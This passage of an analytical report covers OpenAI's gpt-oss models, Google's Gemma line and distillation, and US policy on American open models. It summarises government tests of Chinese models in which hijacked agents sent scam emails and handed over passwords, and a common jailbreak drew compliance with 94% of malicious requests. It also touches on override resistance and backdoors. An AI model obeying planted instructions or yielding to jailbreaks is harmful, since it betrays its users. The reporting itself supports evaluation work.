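| MMLU questions, average of 14 languages | 81.3 | 75.7 | 85.2 |
| MMLU questions in Yoruba | 62.4 | 50.1 | 70.8 |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system prompt | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |

The percentages of right and wrong answers do not add up to 100 because the models sometimes declined to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b declined about 2% of the questions and got 91% wrong, which makes it unsuitable as a factual reference.

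OpenAI explained that smaller models know less about the world and tend to make more up, and that browsing reduces the problem. This is reasonable, and o4-mini also did badly on SimpleQA, but browsing does not help everyone. A hospital that downloads gpt-oss to keep its data off the internet may not want the model sending search queries to the web. It could let the model search the hospital's own documents instead, but that would help mainly with questions about the hospital.

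The language results probably reflect the mostly English training text. gpt-oss-120b was only 2.8 points behind o4-mini in French, but 9 points behind in Swahili and more than 8 in Yoruba. OpenAI had presented the models as a way to lower barriers in emerging markets, where some of the worst-served languages have tens of millions of speakers.

The last row of the table matters to companies that build products on the model. For example, a shop might put refund rules in the system prompt of its customer-service assistant, and a customer might tell the assistant to ignore them. In OpenAI's test of this kind of conflict, gpt-oss-120b followed the system prompt 78% of the time, compared with almost 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know why, and pointed out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist such attempts. Developers who do this take on work that OpenAI does for the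 customers of its closed models.

Some users wanted a broader model. A 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, asks for a 48-billion-parameter model distilled from the closed GPT-5.5, with knowledge up to April 2026 and support for 64 human languages. These are one person's requests, but they correspond fairly closely to the weaknesses OpenAI found in its own tests.

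### A moderation model, then no successor

OpenAI's next open release, on October 29, 2025, was the much more specialised gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as the original gpt-oss models with further training. They have the same two sizes and the same licence as the originals.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the owner of a gaming forum can write a rule against selling accounts, give the model the rule and a post, and get back a label and the reasoning behind it. The owner can change the rule by editing the text, whereas an ordinary moderation system learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled and has to be retrained when the rules change. OpenAI recommended the models for subtle subjects and for platforms that have few labelled examples and can wait a little longer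 for an answer. It developed them with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds shared safety tools for online platforms.

On OpenAI's internal test, which requires a model to apply several policies at once, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are low, and OpenAI acknowledged that systems trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. Still, OpenAI had given away a model that beat its closed flagship on this test. Presumably few customers were paying for GPT-5 to do content moderation, so the release lost OpenAI little revenue.

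In March 2026, OpenAI followed up with a set of ready-made policies on content for teenagers rather than a model. The policies, published in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by early December 2026. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The products OpenAI announced between late September and early November, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and a new image generator, were all closed. The open model in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip tests of August 2026 was still gpt-oss-120b. Amazon compared its new open model Ergo with six other open models on December 1, including Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open, but none were from OpenAI.

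### Where the 2025 models stand now

The gpt-oss models have aged quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gives gpt-oss-120b 12 points on a 2026 version of its index and GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, 38. Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones, so these scores can't be compared with those from August 2025. The gap is largest on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Luna completed half of the tasks on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating office work, while gpt-oss-120b completed none. The gap was smaller on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where gpt-oss-120b scored 34% and Luna scored 54%.

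Luna also removes most of the price advantage. Its listed prices for input and output are higher than those of gpt-oss-120b, but its price for input it has already processed is very low, and on Artificial Analysis's blended measure both models cost about 17 cents per million tokens. gpt-oss-120b is still cheaper per task, at 11 cents against 18, because it writes fewer tokens. In August 2025 a customer could save more than 80% by switching from o4-mini to an open model that was nearly as good. A year later, switching from Luna to gpt-oss-120b saved about 40%, but gpt-oss-120b failed at many of the things Luna could do.

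gpt-oss-120b is still very cheap compared with the strongest closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b* gives Anthropic's Opus 5 51 points, but even on a low effort setting Opus 5 cost $1.10 per task, ten times as much as gpt-oss-120b. On low effort, gpt-oss-120b also produces 205 tokens a second, several times the speed of Opus 5. A company that has to sort millions of short messages might reasonably keep using gpt-oss-120b.

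OpenAI's best models have moved further ahead since then. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 57 on the newest version of the index. Another Artificial Analysis page gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 4, probably on the same version, and places it among the least capable open models of its size.

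Other companies' open models now outperform some of the models OpenAI keeps closed. On a private set of software tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, GPT-5.5 solved 55.3%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6% and Ergo 65.4%. Amazon has an interest in Ergo doing well, but K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-5.5 on the three public benchmarks that Amazon reported with these results. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-5.5 now, it would probably not have the best open model. For that, it would have to release a model closer to the ones it currently sells.

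## Gemma and its place beside Gemini

Google has released open models more regularly than OpenAI has. Its Gemma models are small and open-weight, and Google DeepMind bases them on the same research as Gemini, the closed family that Google sells. The largest Gemma has 31 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b, and this limit on size is the main thing that separates Gemma from Gemini.

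### Four generations

| Generation | Release | Parameters (billions) | Inputs | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2, 7 | Text | 8,192 |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Text | 8,192 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Text; images except in the 1B | 128K; 32K in the 1B |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026; the 12B in June | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26, 31 | Text and images; audio in the three smallest | Up to 256K |

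According to the technical report *Gemma* (2024), Google built the first generation with Gemini's architecture and training methods but left out Gemini's ability to handle images. It intended the 2B model for ordinary processors and small devices, and the 7B model for graphics chips and TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google published the base models as well as the fine-tuned ones, and it has done the same for Gemma 4.

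The main change in Gemma 2 was distillation. Google used it for the 2B and 9B models and trained the 27B from scratch.

Gemma 3 added image input and raised the maximum text length sixteenfold. Long texts are hard to handle on small machines because the model's running record of the text can outgrow the free memory. To limit this, Google made five of every six layers look back only 1,024 tokens and let the sixth cover the whole text, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In a test on a 2B model reading 32,000 tokens, the record added 60% to memory use when every layer covered the whole text, but less than 15% when only one layer in four did. Restricting the other layers hardly worsened the model's predictions.

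Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, as gpt-oss does. The 26B version is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion parameters per token. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, points out that it scores only a little below the 31B on several tests. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present the 12B as a model for laptops. The larger models interpret images with a separate component of 550 million parameters, which the 12B replaces with a single layer of 35 million.

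*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the smallest Gemma 4 as roughly matching the 27B Gemma 3 with a tenth of the parameters. The smaller model scored much higher on the 2026 AIME, with 37.5% against 20.8%, but lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with 60.0% against 67.6%. Google let the Gemma 4 models reason before answering in these tests, and Gemma 3 has no such mode, so part of the gain comes from letting the model write more. The "tenth" also understates the small model's size, because it counts only the 2.3 billion parameters that Google calls "effective". The model has about 5 billion in total, but the others sit in lookup tables that need little computing.

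### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A language model ordinarily learns by guessing the next token of a text and then seeing which token actually came next. In the distillation that Google uses for Gemma, a larger model called the teacher also reads the text and gives a probability to each possible next token. The small model, the student, learns to match those probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

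loss = −Σ T(x) × log S(x)

Here T(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, S(x) is the student's, and the sum is over all possible next tokens. The loss is smallest when S and T are equal for every token.

Suppose the training text reads "She poured the milk into the bowl", the student has to guess the last word, and only four words are possible:

| Next word | Student's guess | Target without a teacher | Target with a teacher |
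|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| bowl | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| jug | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| shoe | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The student computes a raw score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. A training step moves each score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. Without a teacher, "bowl" gets a push of +80, "cup" −40, "jug" −10 and "shoe" −30. This lowers the score for "cup", a sensible answer, more than the score for "shoe". It takes many other sentences about milk to correct this.

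With the teacher, "cup", "bowl" and "jug" each get +10 and "shoe" gets −30, so one sentence teaches the student that the first three words are plausible and "shoe" is not. The loss (using natural logarithms) starts at 1.40 and can fall to 1.03, when the student matches the teacher exactly.

A Gemma model chooses among about 262,000 tokens, and saving a probability for each at every position in trillions of tokens of text would take enormous storage. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 tokens at each position, favouring those to which the teacher model gave higher probabilities. It set the other tokens' probabilities to zero and scaled up those of the sampled tokens to total 100%.

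Google tested the benefit of distillation by training a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens. The version trained from scratch averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks, and the version that learned from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7. Google also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A distilled model with 400 million parameters reached 17, the same as a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch, so distillation made up for a 2.5-fold difference in size, at least among these very small models.

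The gain probably varies with the text. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with two old GPT-2 models in which distilled students needed fewer training steps to reach a given loss, and saved the most steps on text whose next token was hard to predict. That fits the milk example, because a teacher would have little to add to the text if only one word could follow.

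The student needs the teacher only during training. The published files hold the student's weights, and nobody can work out the teacher's weights from them, so the teacher can stay private. While developing Gemma 3, Google found that a larger teacher works better if the student trains for long enough, but a smaller one works better in short runs. This suits a company with very large models that can afford long training runs.

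Google can read the probabilities directly, while outsiders who try to distil a closed model through its paid interface usually see only the words the model picked. In the example, that might be "cup" one time and "bowl" the next.

It is less clear how much of Gemini's ability reaches Gemma through distillation. The teacher for the 9B Gemma 2 was apparently the 27B Gemma 2, which Google also released. But Google distilled every Gemma 3 model, including the largest, so the 27B Gemma 3 must have learned from a model outside the released family. Google described the teacher for the later stages of training only as "large", though a Gemini model is the obvious candidate.

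### What size buys

Google's own tests from March 2025 allow a direct comparison between the largest Gemma and the Gemini models of the time. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.9 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
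| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 29.9 | 44.3 |

Gemma 3 almost caught up with Gemini in mathematics, but Gemini 2.0 Pro gave more than four times as many right answers on factual questions. Better training did little to close that gap. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, at the same 27 billion parameters, the mathematics score rose by 33 points and the factual score by less than one. Larger models did better on factual questions, with scores rising from 2.2% for the 1B Gemma 3 model to 10.0% for the 27B. If Google keeps Gemma small, it can keep improving Gemma's reasoning and still sell Gemini models that answer factual questions much more accurately.

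Google called the 27B "comparable" to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is generous, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and 24.9% on SimpleQA. But people chatting with the models may not notice much difference. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338 and Gemini 2.0 Pro 1380. By the site's rating formula, users would prefer Gemma's answer about 44% of the time. Gemma also outscored Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a closed model that Google built to be cheap, so the free range slightly overlapped the bottom of the paid one.

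The gap between Gemma and Gemini was wider at the start. Gemma 7B, released in February 2024, scored 64.3% on MMLU, while Google said Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass 89.8%, the estimated level of human experts.

Google published comparisons of Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 and with rivals' open models, but its technical report has no table of Gemini scores. Although Gemma 4 shares a number with Gemini 4, Google built it from the technology behind Gemini 3. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, can take in a million tokens, about four times Gemma 4's limit. By November 2026, Google had moved its paid customers to Gemini 4, and the newest Gemma was still Gemma 4, released that spring.

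Among open models, Gemma 4 does very well for its size in users' votes. The 31B model scored 1451 on the Arena site in June 2026, one point above Kimi K2.5 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. But its rank fell quickly, from third among open models on the site at its April launch, according to Google's *Gemma 4*, to eighth in Google's own list by June 19.

The largest Gemma has grown only from 27 to 31 billion parameters since June 2024, though Google may have considered a larger one. A Hugging Face user asked the company to release a 124-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, had apparently mentioned in passing. A commenter on Hacker News wondered whether it was "too good or not good enough", and nobody outside Google seems to know. If Google withheld the model because it would have competed with Gemini, that would be the best evidence that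 Google limits Gemma's size deliberately, but Google would also have withheld a disappointing model.

Keeping Gemma weaker also saves Google some safety testing. For Gemma 3, Google followed the rule of thumb that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a less capable one, and it ran fewer dangerous-capability tests than it might have otherwise.

### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

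Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own licence, the Gemma Terms of Use. The terms allowed commercial use and modification but included a list of prohibited uses, and anyone who passed on Gemma or a modified version had to bind the next user to the same restrictions. Google reserved the right to restrict any use that it reasonably believed broke the terms.

Google could hardly enforce this against anonymous users with downloaded copies. But a company with a product built on Gemma had to take it seriously, because Google might later interpret the list of prohibited uses differently from the company's lawyers. *Google launches truly open source Gemma 4* reports that developers had long criticised the terms as "permissive but controlled".

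Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026. The new licence drops the earlier list of prohibited uses and is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions. DataNorth's *Google releases Gemma 4* notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has the same licence. Raschka sees the benefit mainly as convenience, because a standard licence is easier for researchers and companies to evaluate. The change does not apply to Gemma 3 and earlier models, so a company that built on one of those has to switch models to benefit.

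Gemma did not meet the stricter definition of open source, because Google described the training data only in broad categories such as web documents, code and images. Some coverage nevertheless said that Gemma had gone from open weights to open source.

### Phones, cloud and chips

When compressed, the weights of the smallest Gemma 4 model need about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, which a phone can spare. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0* reports that Google worked with its Pixel phone team and the chipmakers Qualcomm and MediaTek to make the two smallest models run offline. Google also offered developers a preview of Gemma 4 through AICore, the part of Android that runs AI models on the phone. When an app uses the phone's own model, neither the app's developer nor Google has to pay for servers to run the model.

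Customers who need a bigger machine can rent one from Google Cloud, which offered the two largest Gemma 4 models on its TPUs for both answering requests and further training. The customer pays for the chips even though the model is free. Google had trained all of the Gemma 4 models on TPUs, using 10,240 of them for the 31B, so it already knew that Gemma worked well on them. But vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, supported Gemma 4 on AMD and Intel chips as well as TPUs from the first day, so Gemma probably gives customers only a small reason to choose Google's chips.

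Google acknowledges that it has commercial reasons for releasing Gemma. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, calls open technology "good for our company" and mentions Android and Kubernetes, a program for managing large numbers of servers. Google gave both away and made money from services around them.

### The senator and AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented sexual assault allegations about her and links to nonexistent news articles. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for consumers or for answering factual questions, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025). On October 31, Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models.

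Google's defence is consistent with its own tests, in which the largest Gemma 3 model had answered only a tenth of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The defence is little comfort to the subject of a false story, and someone who uses a website to ask about a senator is unlikely to have read the test results.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but left it available elsewhere. VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* reported that developers could still use it through Google's API. They could also download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. Anyone who already had a copy could ask it the same question and perhaps get the same false story, and Google could not correct that copy.

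The same fact was reassuring to developers. People who used Gemma on the AI Studio website lost access at short notice because of a complaint that had nothing to do with them, but those who ran their own copies were unaffected.

Gemma later returned to AI Studio. Willison (2026) used the 31B model through AI Studio's API on the day Google released Gemma 4, and Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* now links to that model on AI Studio's website.

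### A line of models and a single release

Someone who builds on an open model also needs to know whether its developer will release a successor. An old copy keeps working, but its knowledge goes out of date and better models appear. The knowledge in gpt-oss ends in June 2024, and OpenAI has published no general-purpose successor. Gemma 4's training data runs to January 2025, which was no longer recent when the model was released, but Gemma 3 users at least had a newer model to move to.

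The 31B scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on SciCode partly because it was released later. It scored 43% in Google's tests, and gpt-oss-120b scored 34% in Artificial Analysis's, but the margin is uncertain because the testers differed. The 31B also does more computation for each token, because it uses all of its parameters and gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion.

Gemma is a more credible commitment than OpenAI's gpt-oss. Google has kept it going for four generations, has prepared it for Android phones and its own cloud, and had counted a billion downloads by August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). It also keeps making specialised versions. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Google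 would let down its own phone and cloud customers if it dropped Gemma, while OpenAI has much less to lose if it doesn't release a second gpt-oss.

Google has published four generations of Gemma but is not obliged to publish a fifth. The wait between generations has grown from four months to more than eight and then to almost thirteen. Meta released Llama models for more than two years before it turned to a closed model. Gemma models have also been small, so a developer who wants a successor to gpt-oss-120b at the same size has little reason to expect one from Google.

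## The US government's case for American open models

Neither OpenAI nor Google has promised another open model. The US government wants American companies to keep publishing such models, and made this official policy in July 2025. Its main concern is China. If people around the world are going to build on free models, officials want those models to be American rather than Chinese.

### What the Action Plan recommends

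The Trump administration made a practical and political case for open models in America's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025. It argued that start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider, that businesses can use one with data they cannot send to outsiders, and that academics often need a model's weights for rigorous experiments (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also argued that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", which gives them "geostrategic value", so America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

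The White House's plan was a change of direction. In *The White House's plan for open models*, a line-by-line reading in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert noted that President Biden's executive order on AI had said little about open models, except that the largest would need testing before release, like closed models of the same size. A later report from Biden's Commerce Department was much friendlier to open models but had less power to set policy.

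The Action Plan recommends five actions to support open models:

- Develop a financial market for computing power, so that a university or start-up can buy time on chips without signing a long contract with a large cloud company.
- Give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation.
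- Lay the foundations for a permanent organisation to run NAIRR.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research.
- Bring companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

None of the five actions has a budget or a deadline, and none pays or requires a company to release anything. The administration leaves that decision "fundamentally up to the developer". The actions would mostly help people who want to train or use open models but lack the resources, which OpenAI and Google already have.

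In the plan, the administration also tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI is also to look for security problems such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone could trigger later.

### What the government has done since

The testing has produced the most visible results. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and by the end of July 2026 it had also assessed a newer DeepSeek model, two from Moonshot and one from Z.ai.

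The federal government has also put some money into American open models. On August 14, 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, $75 million of it from the foundation, for Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. The Action Plan probably didn't prompt the award, because it came out only three weeks earlier and an award of that size takes longer to arrange.

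In 2026 the administration gave open models a more concrete advantage. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, listed in the White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* as "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security", that lets the government examine certain powerful models up to 30 days before their release. On August 4 officials told the leading companies which models they meant. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the tests would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open American models would be exempt. The tests are voluntary, although industry executives thought skipping them would be risky. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House did not intend to publish the framework, and open models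 might still face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

This exemption does little to encourage a counter-release, because a model weaker than the company's best would probably not have to be tested anyway. It matters more to a company that wants to publish a model near the frontier. The exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, since a company cannot recall published weights.

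Other signals from Washington were mixed. In August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. In November, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026), said Trump saw Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the protector of open models. That month, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was asking lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The administration still supported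 open models, but the industry apparently still feared restrictions.

### Free models as global standards

The case for encouraging American open models depends on four claims: that widely used open models become standards that are hard to displace, that it matters which country a model comes from, that American companies will publish too few good open models if the government leaves them alone, and that government encouragement changes what they publish.

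The claim about standards is plausible because people build fine-tuned versions, software and staff experience around a model. Xinhua reported in March 2026 that Alibaba led in user-made variants, which suggests that this was happening with Qwen. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October 2026, calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst who supported the Action Plan, told FedScoop that open releases would speed adoption of American tools and standards abroad.

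Developers' default choice of open model has already changed once. Many built on Llama in 2023 and 2024, and two years later they were building on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Switching is fairly easy because the same free programs run models from many companies. If Chinese models could displace Llama that quickly, American models can probably displace Qwen, but then an American lead wouldn't last either. A standard that included chips would be harder to displace, since replacing a data centre costs far more than downloading a different model.

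Open weights are also an odd way to gain influence over other countries, because users do not depend on the supplier. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the administration's enthusiasm for open models as surprising, though not its motive. A foreign ministry that runs Gemma on its own servers is hardly a customer, and Washington cannot threaten to switch the model off.

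### What government testers found in Chinese models

Members of Congress made the case against Chinese models before the Action Plan came out. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused DeepSeek of sending users' data to China, censoring answers and apparently using stolen American technology. The complaint about data applies to DeepSeek's app. Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that running the downloaded weights on your own machine sends nothing to China.

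CAISI's tests are more relevant to open models, because CAISI also ran downloaded weights on its own servers. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public and some private. The main results were:

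- The best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. Some of them sent scam emails or handed over passwords in the simulation.
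- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, warning that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that including a model did not mean endorsing it, according to MeriTalk.

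Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, used private tests that nobody could reproduce and compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The last objection is wrong, since the comparison included gpt-oss. But the other three American models were closed, and CAISI's summary gives no separate hijacking or jailbreaking figures for gpt-oss, so readers of the summary cannot tell how much of the difference comes from a model being Chinese and how much from its being open or cheaply made. Keeping the tests private does prevent developers from training models on the questions. The lack of a reported backdoor is little evidence either way, because a tester would have to guess the trigger to find one.

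CAISI made a fairer comparison possible in December 2025, when it published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking with the gpt-oss scores beside it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Test | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
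| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, the only American open model in the table, on seven of the eight tests, and V3.1 beat it on six. Among the open models, gpt-oss was the weakest on everything except hacking. The American dominance that Lutnick described came from closed models. These results support the concern about open models raised in the Action Plan far better than Lutnick's boast did.

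In the same evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese model's origin therefore affects its answers, but a company using it in English or Spanish would rarely notice, and anyone with the weights can try to train the bias away.

### Eight months behind, by one measure

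By 2026 CAISI was estimating how far Chinese models trailed American ones. It borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek has a 50% chance.

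CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it hard to argue that it picked them to favor American models.

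The earlier finding about cost did not hold for V4 Pro. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

The finding about security also weakened. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. It resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These mixed results suggest that security depends more on the developer's effort than on its nationality. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open model can get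 around its safeguards, which is also true of American open models.

CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, almost a year after the Action Plan called for leading American open models.

Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on about 20. The results were preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

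The remaining worry is that businesses will depend on Chinese models. China's government could tell its companies to stop publishing them, and a business that had built on Kimi would still have a working model, but one that slowly went out of date. That is a reason to want alternatives, but American companies don't guarantee new open releases either. Meta kept its best model closed for half a year, and OpenAI has not replaced gpt-oss.

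### Whether companies would publish enough unaided

A company that publishes the weights of a strong model may lose sales, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, start-ups and, if the administration is right, the country. Economists would therefore expect companies to publish fewer such models than the public would want. The gap in OpenAI's releases of open-weight language models between 2019 and 2025 fits this expectation.

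In August 2025, while working at Ai2, Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which called for at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate assumed above for gpt-oss, 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year, more than twice the National Science Foundation's total contribution to Ai2. Ai2 would have been an obvious candidate for the money, but that doesn't make Lambert's argument wrong. A laboratory funded to publish open models would have no better product to protect, unlike OpenAI and Google, which can release as little as suits their paid business.

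Events in 2026 weakened the case for public funding of American open models. Meta made Muse Spark open-weight and Amazon released Ergo, both apparently for commercial reasons, and Ergo came within 14 points of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index Raschka uses. Whether such releases continue depends on a few companies' plans.

The companies mainly asked for freedom to publish. On July 24, 2026, a group of them issued a statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in releasing weights but opposed premature restrictions. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique that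 lawmakers should not confuse with unlawful copying.

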